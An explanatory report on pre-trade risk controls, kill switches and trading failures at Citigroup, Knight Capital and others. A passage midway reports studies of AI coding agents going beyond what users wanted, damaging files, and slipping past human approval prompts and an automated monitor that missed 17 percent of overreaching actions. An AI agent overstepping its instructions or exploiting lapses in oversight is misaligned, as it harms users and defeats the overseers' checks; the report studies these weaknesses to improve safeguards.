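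In a stock that trades a million shares a day, the original setting allowed a single order for five million. A trader who meant to buy 50,000 shares and typed two extra zeros would have stayed within the limit. At 30 percent of daily volume, the program would have stopped any order over 300,000 shares, so one extra zero would have triggered it. The firm also had separate caps on the number of shares and the dollar value of an order, which might have caught the larger mistake, but the exchange found the volume control too loose to add much to them.

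The broker's price control was also too wide. It allowed a 5 percent difference for stocks above $50, although the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3 percent. If a stock was trading at $100, an order to buy at $104 would have passed the control and could have produced a trade that the exchange considered clearly erroneous.

FindKnowDo adds that Cowen had settled with four regulatory bodies in September 2023 over the same volume control, and had told them that it had fixed the problem or was fixing it, but the problem remained. The FX News Group account says that neither firm had a relevant disciplinary history, which is hard to reconcile with those settlements. The $85,000 fine was less than the SEC's estimate of what such controls would cost to maintain for two years, so it was a weak incentive to act sooner. Including a related matter, the firm paid $225,000.

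FINRA has brought similar cases. Flow Traders paid $50,000 in 2024 because its cap on a single order exceeded the average daily volume of most of the securities FINRA sampled, according to FX News Group's *Flow Traders to pay $50k fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules*. In November of that year, FINRA fined Morgan Stanley $1 million, according to Dale (2024) in the trade publication Compliance Week. One of the bank's checks for duplicate orders applied the same standard limit to several hundred customers with different trading habits, some of whom entered orders manually. FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley to pay $1M fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules* adds that the bank had no documented reason for that limit, or for price limits wider than the exchanges' guidelines.

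These cases partly resolve the old complaint that "appropriate" limits are impossible to define. Regulators now compare a broker's price limits with the exchanges' guidelines for erroneous trades and ask for a reason if the limits are wider, so a cautious broker can set its limits by those guidelines. Credit limits have no such public benchmark, because they depend on how much a particular customer can afford to lose.

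A limit that is too high can meet every formal requirement except the one that it be appropriate. The check still runs automatically before the order leaves, and only the broker can change it. The annual review can list it, and the chief executive can sign the certificate. Ordinary trading won't expose the fault, because even a well-chosen limit blocks few orders when customers make few mistakes. Firms also have a reason to set limits high, since customers complain when a tight limit blocks a good order but don't complain about a loose one until something goes wrong.

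To find out whether a limit is too high, a firm has to test it with orders the limit should block. FINRA lists such testing among its effective practices and suggests asking, for example, whether the settings would block a large order in a thinly traded stock. A trial order for four times a stock's daily volume would have passed Cowen's volume control, so the firm could have learned that the limit was too high without waiting for a real mistake.

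## Warnings a trader can dismiss and blocks a trader cannot

A limit protects the market only if the order actually stops when it goes over. Trading firms use both hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block rejects the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block shows a warning, which the trader can dismiss and send the order anyway. (Hospital infusion pumps have hard and soft limits on drug doses.)

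Firms use soft blocks because a hard block has to allow the largest order anyone might properly want to send. Suppose a desk occasionally sells $3 billion of shares at once but usually sells less than $100 million. A hard block at $4 billion allows all of these orders, but it also allows a $580 million order from a trader who meant to type $58 million. A soft block at $100 million in effect adds human review for unusual orders only, and it catches this mistake if the trader reads the warning.

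On 2 May 2022 a mistaken order at Citigroup triggered soft blocks, hard blocks and a final confirmation screen on its way to the market. Two British regulators later published accounts detailed enough to compare what the trader stopped with what the fixed limits stopped.

### A number in the wrong box

The trader worked in London for Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's international broker-dealer. The firm had received a request to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares. One of the tools for building such a basket of shares was not working, so the trader entered the order directly in the desk's order management system, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets.

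The system had one box for the dollar value of the basket and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth roughly $444 billion, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

A missing price feed then hid the slip. One field on the screen normally showed the value of the basket, which was the number of units times the index price. Without the feed, the system used a price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

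### What each layer stopped

At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screenfuls. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks and the other 646 from soft ones. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first without reading the whole list, which dismissed all 646 soft warnings at once.

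The most useful warning was probably the one for the bank's $100 million soft block on the basket's total value. The basket triggered it, but without the price feed the warning showed only that the system could not find the total, and it appeared at the bottom of the list.

The system then showed a "Final Trade Confirmation" with the number of orders left and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". Bad design explains much of the failure at the first pop-up, but this second window was brief and showed the correct total.

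| Stage | What happened | Value stopped | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry | The trader created 349 orders by mistake | None | $444 billion |
| Soft blocks | The trader overrode all the warnings | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | The system rejected 58 orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | The trader clicked "OK" | None | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | The software refused 7 orders | $7 billion | $189 billion |
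| Controls during trading | The software suspended 242 orders | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Cancellation at 09:10 | The trader cancelled what was left | All unsold shares | None, with $1.4 billion already sold |

The last subtraction does not come out exactly, probably because the FCA rounded the larger amounts. Blocking the $7 billion was partly luck, since the software rejected those seven orders because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday.

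The trader's choice of a volume-weighted algorithm limited the damage too. This type of algorithm spreads a sale over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading, so it never offered the whole $189 billion at once. Even so, it sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute, which was more than the trader had meant to sell in total.

Citigroup lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Mellor (2022) reported in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* that Sweden's main index fell 7.9 percent. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the falls, but Citigroup attributed the crash to its trader's error.

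The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. Sloan (2024), in *Trader’s ‘fat finger’ costs Citi $79 million after U.K. fines bank*, put the total at $79 million, well above the trading loss.

### The limits that were missing or too loose

The FCA concluded that one more hard block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the bank had set the limit at $4 billion. The bank had not extended this block to the London version of the system. With it, the system would have cancelled all 349 orders before sending any.

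The London desk had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to an exchange or an outside broker. Orders sent to an algorithm had a soft block at 30 percent, which the trader overrode along with the other warnings. The FCA found that the 95 percent block would also have stopped the entire basket.

The main hard block was a cap of $2 billion on each stock in the basket. The trader intended to trade an average of about $166,000 a stock, so the cap was about 12,000 times the average intended order. The 291 orders that passed averaged more than $670 million each. Three days later Citigroup lowered the cap to $250 million, which would have let through at most $73 billion of those 291 orders.

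Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 this control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Other controls, including one on how fast the algorithm sent orders, caused the remaining suspensions.

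By 13 May the bank had added the $4 billion basket block in London, extended the 95 percent block to algorithms and put the price threshold back to 5 percent. But the new basket block would miss a smaller version of the same error. A trader who meant to sell $500,000 of the index but typed 500,000 into the units box would create a basket worth about $3.8 billion, more than twice what Citigroup sold by mistake. The average order in it would be about $11 million, so the new cap on each stock would probably not stop it either. The main protection would again be a warning that the trader could dismiss.

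A firm can also disable a hard control without noticing. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a case from January 2021, when Citigroup switched off some redundant checks in the software that sends orders to exchanges. Because of a bug, this also disabled the check for duplicate orders. In May the firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one stock, more than a million in all. The exchange detected the problem, but Citigroup's own monitors did not, because a disabled check produces no alerts. Staff then cancelled the order by hand.

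At Citigroup, traders could also change some limits themselves. A block that traders cannot override offers little protection if they can raise the limit that triggers it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size of automated price quotes without the approval required by bank policy. They raised the limit 31 times.

### The people watching the screens

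Two teams were supposed to watch these orders as they traded. The main team was on scheduled leave and, at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared, handed over to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. One post on the main team had also been vacant for a year.

Within six seconds of the orders' arrival, the monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The covering desk escalated none of them. Its staff were busy with clients asking why the market was falling. They rang other trading desks and read the newswires to find out, when they could have learned the cause from the alerts on their own screen.

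The second team saw only eight of the 234 suspension alerts because its software had filtered out the rest. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. When nobody replied, it waited four hours before following up. Staff at Knight Capital also failed to act on warning e-mails before its software failure in 2012.

The trader found the mistake after opening a risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected to see an exposure of about $1.1 billion, from which the desk would gain if share prices rose. Instead, the system showed a rapidly growing $800 million exposure in the opposite direction. The trader went back to the order system, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

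By then the automated controls had suspended most of the value, but 42 orders worth $24.6 billion were still trading. Without the cancellation, the algorithm could have gone on selling them for the rest of the day. The trader recognised the problem because they knew what the desk's position should have been. None of the fixed limits compared the position with what the trader intended.

The trader missed the error on two screens designed to catch it, then found it on a third 11 minutes later while checking something else. The hard blocks were more dependable. They stopped 56 percent of the basket's value before it reached the algorithm, and a basket block would have stopped all of it. For errors this large, the case strongly favours a hard block over a confirmation box.

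The case is weak evidence of how often soft blocks work, because regulators don't publish notices about slips that traders correct after a warning. The person confirming the order had also just made the mistake, and a colleague seeing the $196 billion total for the first time might well have questioned it. The case does show the benefit of a tighter hard block, but the regulators do not report how many legitimate orders one would have rejected.

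### How often people approve what they are asked

Citigroup's traders had shown earlier signs of being used to clicking through warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent a basket that then traded far too slowly. The trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives no figure for how often traders overrode them.

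Better figures exist for AI coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files on a developer's computer. Many ask for permission before certain actions. Unlike soft blocks, these prompts may appear for routine actions as well as unusual ones, so a developer can see dozens in a day.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users approved 93 percent of requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a careful reader would also have approved nearly all of them. But users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans for a piece of work, so people can give considered answers when the same product asks them about something larger.

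To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results when it announced that the automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and might have been more careful on a real project. The low stakes less easily explain the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start.

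The automated check is an AI model that judges each action, so its 89 percent is not evidence for fixed limits. In a separate Anthropic test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said the check was not a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many people approve agents' actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67 percent among the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without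 close review than those who did not, at 70 percent against 43 percent. The survey cannot show what caused this difference. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may be tired of the prompts. A trading firm could make the same mistake if it loosened a soft block because its records showed that traders always dismissed it.

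Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Citigroup's soft warning about the basket total similarly left out the total.

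People do refuse requests when the prompts are few and clear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of the excessive ones. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, although the two tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

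Another group of 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never", which was a hard block. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant later asked about excessive actions, they approved 67 percent of them. The comparison with the first group is imperfect, because these participants saw only the requests their own rules sent them, and Yan assigned some of them to the group without randomisation. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without showing anyone a prompt.

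## Shutting off a system that is already trading

At Citigroup the software carried out a person's typing error, but at Knight Capital, an American broker-dealer, the software itself was faulty and the customers' orders were correct. On 1 August 2012 Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small orders from individual investors, and lost over $460 million.

Knight was then handling about 10 percent of all trading in listed US stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of the failure. It settled the SEC's first case under the market access rule, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

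### Old code on one server of eight

Knight's order router received parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers. The fault developed in four steps over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg. It left the code on the servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was full.
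3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for individual investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

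When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders and kept sending them after the parent order was filled. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not send this information to the router.

On average, each of the 212 orders led to about 19,000 trades totaling about 1.9 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted positions: it owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices. The SEC refused to reverse the trades, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*.

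In the SEC's 2010 example, a runaway algorithm sent 1,000 orders a second for two minutes. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes, though the trades were smaller. People took longer to step in than the SEC had assumed in its example.

### Checks in the wrong place

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally, all of which came before the router. The 212 parent orders passed these checks because nothing was wrong with them. The router then turned them into millions of child orders, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges.

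The SEC gave an example of what was missing, a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. For each parent order, such a control could apply this test:

child shares filled + child shares still open + new child order ≤ size of parent order

If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders of 100, the eleventh fails. The customer supplies this limit with each order, so nobody can set it too high, whereas a broker must use judgment to set a credit threshold or a maximum order size.

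Power Peg's old counter had done the same job, but it was part of the router's code, and a change to that code disabled it. A separate program at the last step before the exchange would have been safer because it would not have depended on the router working properly.

Daniel Hawke, who ran the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, said in the press release on the case that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned (SEC, 2013). In its 2011 assessment of its controls, Knight had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering a fault in the router.

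One price control did apply to child orders, keeping them within 9.5 percent of the best quote at the time the parent order arrived. But it did not cover orders received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction, such as the 212. In any case, a price control cannot detect that an order has already been filled.

### A limit connected to nothing

When Knight's systems could not match a trade to an unfilled parent order, they put it in a holding account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position (purchases plus short sales). Exceeding the limit had no effect on trading, because Knight had not linked the account to any automatic stop. Knight knew how to build such a link, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed profit-and-loss limits.

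Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. The monitoring tool showed positions after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the viewer had to know them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in the 33 Account at the open, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account mixed trades from several sources.

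The European Commission's RTS 6 later called for real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading or a breach of pre-trade limits. With an alert, Knight's staff would not have had to remember the limit, but they would still have had to decide what to do.

From about 8:01 that morning, orders intended for trading before the market opened set off an error, and an internal system e-mailed a group of Knight staff about it. By the 9:30 open, it had sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault.

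### How soon the $2 million limit would have acted

The rough calculation below uses the SEC's figures to estimate how much an automatic stop would have saved. The SEC did not make this estimate itself.

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million a second

At that average rate, the position would have reached $2 million in about 0.8 seconds. The table applies the same rate to higher limits. The losses are estimates based on the assumption that Knight would have lost about 7 percent of any position, the same share it lost of the whole.

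| Limit on gross position | Time to reach it | Loss at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The position probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty. At an eighth of the average rate, it would have taken 6.5 seconds to reach $2 million. Orders already on their way to the exchanges would have raised it somewhat above that.

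A $2 million stop might also have been impractical. The 33 Account held several kinds of positions, and a busy day might have pushed it over the limit even when nothing was wrong. The SEC does not report how often that happened. But Knight could have set the limit at $200 million and still have stopped the router in a minute and a half. Almost any limit would have prevented most of Knight's loss if it had been linked to the router, unlike at Citigroup, where the size of each limit mattered a great deal.

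### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, since undoing the latest change is a sensible response to many software faults. The old Power Peg code remained on those servers and incoming orders still carried the flag, so more parent orders set off the same fault.

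If Knight had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have done little harm. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance might require staff to disconnect the router if an account passes $50 million and nobody can explain why within a minute. People seldom know the cause during an incident, and each further minute Knight spent investigating added an average of nearly $150 million to its position.

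Knight could have learned this from an earlier, smaller loss. In October 2011, after a weekend test of its disaster recovery plans, one of its desks kept using the test data to produce quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant. It also faulted the firm for leaving unused code on live servers, not retesting that code and not having a second technician check the software installation. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that some of these findings resembled Regulation SCI, a set of technology rules that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted and that would not have covered all broker-dealers. The market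 access rule does not mention software installation. The SEC relied on the rule's general requirement that brokers manage the risks of market access, so a broker that reads only the list of checks will underestimate what the rule requires.

### What a kill switch does

A kill switch cancels a participant's open orders and blocks new ones, though some versions do only one of the two. The block is essential against a fault like Knight's, because cancelling orders doesn't stop faulty software from sending more.

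Article 12 of RTS 6 requires the investment firms it covers to have their own switch for cancelling orders. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

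The duty to identify the source addresses one of Knight's difficulties. A firm that can trace the bad orders to one algorithm can cancel those orders and leave the rest of its business alone. If it can't, it has to choose between cutting off everything and waiting while someone investigates. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a page that the trading-software company built for this purpose. The user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and has to confirm the request before the page sends it.

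In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority addressed firms' question about whether they must connect all their systems so that a single button cancels every order, their own and their clients', in every type of asset. It replied that a firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately as an emergency measure.

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel orders but does not mention blocking new ones. A firm that met only this requirement could cancel its orders on every venue and see its algorithm replace them a moment later. The shutdown requirement in Article 15 of RTS 6 helps with an algorithm that repeats the same strategy, but a firm would be wise to build a block on new orders into the switch as well.

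A firm's own switch may also fail along with the rest of its systems, which is one reason for exchanges to have theirs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

- the member asks for it because a technical problem prevents it from deleting its own orders;
- the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders;
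- the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

Other parties may also be able to start the process. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), written for the European venues of its BrokerTec business, has separate procedures for requests from the customer, the venue, the clearing house and the regulator.

Some exchanges also cancel orders when a member's connection drops. According to Cboe Digital's *Risk Controls*, that exchange cancels all open session orders if the connection used to enter them fails for any reason, provided the member has turned the feature on. Without this feature, the orders could keep trading at old prices while the member could not cancel them. The feature alone would not have helped Knight, because the router stayed connected throughout. But it does let a firm clear many of its open orders by disconnecting a runaway system.

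### From Knight to the exchanges' switches

The failure at Knight prompted American exchanges to develop switches of this kind. Less than two months later, on 28 September 2012, the Industry Working Group, made up of exchanges, brokers and investment firms, wrote to the SEC. It proposed that each exchange track a member's "Peak Net Notional Exposure" and apply automatic limits to it, which would be mandatory for all broker-dealers. The group also suggested looking into a combined control across exchanges, run by the clearing agencies that settle American stock trades.

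The proposed measure's usefulness in Knight's case depends on whether "net" means offsetting trades across stocks or only within each stock. If purchases in one stock offset sales in another, Knight's final exposure was only $350 million, compared with $6.65 billion gross. At the average rate, exposure would have taken nearly 26 minutes to reach $200 million, instead of 81 seconds. Netting trades only within each stock avoids this delay.

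The SEC held a public roundtable in October. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* describes a suggestion that exchanges halt a broker's activity once it passed a set volume. Panellists also wanted safeguards against using this "kill switch" at the wrong moment. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* reports that they asked for several layers and thresholds, and for time to communicate and explain before the switch was triggered. Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* that exchanges in the United States and Europe were starting to build such systems by December.

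Progress was slow until another failure, this time at an exchange, interrupted trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks on 22 August 2013. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, called in the heads of the exchanges and, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Calls for Kill Switches Post-Nasdaq Outage*, asked for kill switches. That November, the exchanges and FINRA responded that after a year's work they were still trying to agree on a common switch for stocks.

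Individual exchanges went ahead with their own kill switches. Compliance Week reported that Nasdaq wanted to offer an optional one by March 2014, NYSE's parent company planned something similar, and the exchange group BATS already had one. Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014) quotes a press report that said Nasdaq's switch would cut off a member that breached preset limits, and presented it as part of the industry's response to Knight Capital's trading failure.

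### The switch at the New York Stock Exchange

NYSE currently combines a manual switch with automatic limits. The technical specification for its trading platform (NYSE, 2025) describes these controls, which are based on Rule 7.19 of the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*.

The manual switch has separate commands to cancel orders waiting for an auction, cancel other open orders and block new ones. A firm can apply it to everything under its market participant identifier or to one part of the business, such as a single desk, if it has given that part its own sub-identifier. A blocked firm can still cancel orders. The exchange's usual restrictions on cancelling still apply, so some orders will remain in place if a firm uses the switch shortly before an auction.

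The member that enters the orders can use the switch. The clearing firm that settles the member's trades can use it only with the member's consent, according to the SEC order on the rule. This leaves a gap, because a clearing firm may have to cover the losses of a member that refused consent. Within each firm, only staff with the highest level of access can use the switch.

In August 2025, NYSE took away the ability of floor brokers, who trade on the exchange floor for other members, to set risk controls on trades under another member's identifier. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) records that the exchange agreed in February 2026 to restore and expand this ability, including the kill switch, after both floor brokers and members asked for it back. They argued that floor brokers see market changes in real time and can adjust limits promptly.

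The main automatic limit is on gross credit, the dollar value of a firm's open orders and trades in a day. Purchases and sales both add to the total, so the limit would have covered Knight's short positions as well as its purchases. The firm chooses in advance whether, when it reaches the limit, the exchange will only send a notification, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel open ones except those waiting for an auction. The exchange also sends e-mails at 50, 75 and 90 percent of the limit.

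A total of this kind also counts ordinary business, so a firm that normally trades $2 billion a day on the exchange needs a limit above $2 billion. The limit protects an active firm least at the open, when Knight's router failed, because nearly all of it is still available to a faulty algorithm. A limit on positions, like the one on the 33 Account, can be much tighter because purchases and sales of the same stock cancel out.

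The exchange calculates the credit total in a process separate from the one that handles orders, so one or more orders may trade after the firm has passed the limit. NYSE suggests limits on single orders to reduce this risk. Each exchange in the NYSE group also keeps its own total, so none counts a firm's whole exposure.

NYSE offers two faster controls that act on each order as it arrives. One limits the number of orders within a period of between half a second and 30 seconds. The other counts duplicates by comparing each buy order with the previous buy order from the same source, and each sell order with the previous sell order. If the stock, price or quantity differs, the count goes back to one. Faulty software that alternated between two stocks would therefore never trigger the duplicate control. Knight's faulty software traded 154 stocks, so the limit on the number of orders would have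 been the better protection.

The controls also differ in what it takes to start trading again.

| What stopped the orders | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|
| The limit on the number of orders, or on duplicates | Nothing: the exchange accepts orders again once the count falls |
| The gross credit limit, with a block | The total must be under the limit, and the member must approve, as must the clearing firm in some cases |
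| The manual block | The firm that applied the block must lift it |
| For options, at least 25 breaches of activity limits across a firm's products within a set time | The firm must e-mail the exchange, whose staff lift the block by hand |

An automatic restart suits a short burst of orders, but it would let a persistent fault continue at whatever rate the limit allowed. A manual restart makes someone look at the problem first. A member can't lift a block that its clearing firm applied, even if it is sure it has fixed the fault. This keeps the decision away from the people most eager to resume trading.

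### What a shutdown costs

A firm that stops trading still owns whatever it has bought. Suppose a dealer buys $50 million of shares at NYSE and plans to sell a similar basket there to offset the risk. If a block on the dealer's orders takes effect before the sale, the exchange rejects the sale and any other new order from the dealer. A 2 percent fall in the market would then cost the dealer $1 million.

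The dealer may be able to sell on another exchange, since NYSE's block applies only to its own market, but the faulty software can also send orders there. A switch covering every exchange would stop the software from trading, but it would also stop the dealer from selling its position. Sub-identifiers partly solve this, because the firm can block the desk running the faulty software and let another desk reduce the risk.

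A false alarm also affects other traders. A mistaken firm-wide stop at Knight would have removed a broker involved in about a tenth of US stock trading. NYSE assigns a designated market maker to certain stocks to help run their auctions. Under Rule 7.19, a market maker whose orders have been blocked by an automatic limit can't run an auction that includes its own orders until the exchange reinstates it. Buyers and sellers may then get worse prices in a stock that had no problem.

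These costs explain why the panellists in 2012 wanted a conversation before the kill switch was triggered. But at their average rate of growth, Knight's positions would have increased by almost $300 million during a two-minute telephone call. If a position is growing slowly enough, it would make more sense to have the conversation at a warning level, such as 50 or 75 percent of the limit, and to let the final limit stop trading without one.

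A manual switch also depends on someone deciding to use it. Knight's senior staff saw the positions at the open, and its technology staff knew that something was wrong with the router. They spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. A kill switch at the exchange would have given them another way to stop, but they would still have had to make the same decision with the same poor information. Whoever presses the switch has to answer for the lost business if the alarm is false, which is a reason to wait a little longer.

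An automatic limit removes the hesitation, but only if someone has set it. The working group wanted exchange limits to be mandatory, but at NYSE they are optional for stock trading. If a member leaves its credit limit blank, the exchange applies no credit limit to its orders, though the exchange's other rules still apply. The member must still run its own checks under the market access rule, and NYSE Regulation's *Broker-Dealer Member Annual Compliance Memo* (2026) reminds members not to rely on the exchange's controls alone.

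## Price bands and pauses in single stocks

Pre-trade checks and kill switches can't prevent a collapse in which many firms sell at once or stop buying while each stays within its own limits. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American exchanges adopted price bands and trading pauses to address this kind of collapse.

### The flash crash

At 2:32 that afternoon, with shares already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. According to a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff, published that September, the company used an execution algorithm instructed only to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

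That instruction created a feedback loop. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If volume rose to 60,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would sell 5,400. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell a position of the same size using people and several algorithms.

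At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes. During the stop, selling pressure eased and buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single episode can't show what would have happened without it.

Individual shares had no such common pause, and many kept falling after the futures had turned. Trading firms' systems had stopped because the price moves exceeded internal risk limits or looked like bad data. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but together the firms removed most of the buyers. Some market orders then traded against stub quotes, placeholder prices of a cent or $100,000 that market makers had not expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities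 took place at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices.

The fund company's order may not fully explain the crash. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the E-Mini on that day and others, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed is still disputed.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel the trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price, under their rules for clearly erroneous trades. These rules let an exchange cancel a trade made at an obviously wrong price, so some trading errors can be reversed even after the order has executed.

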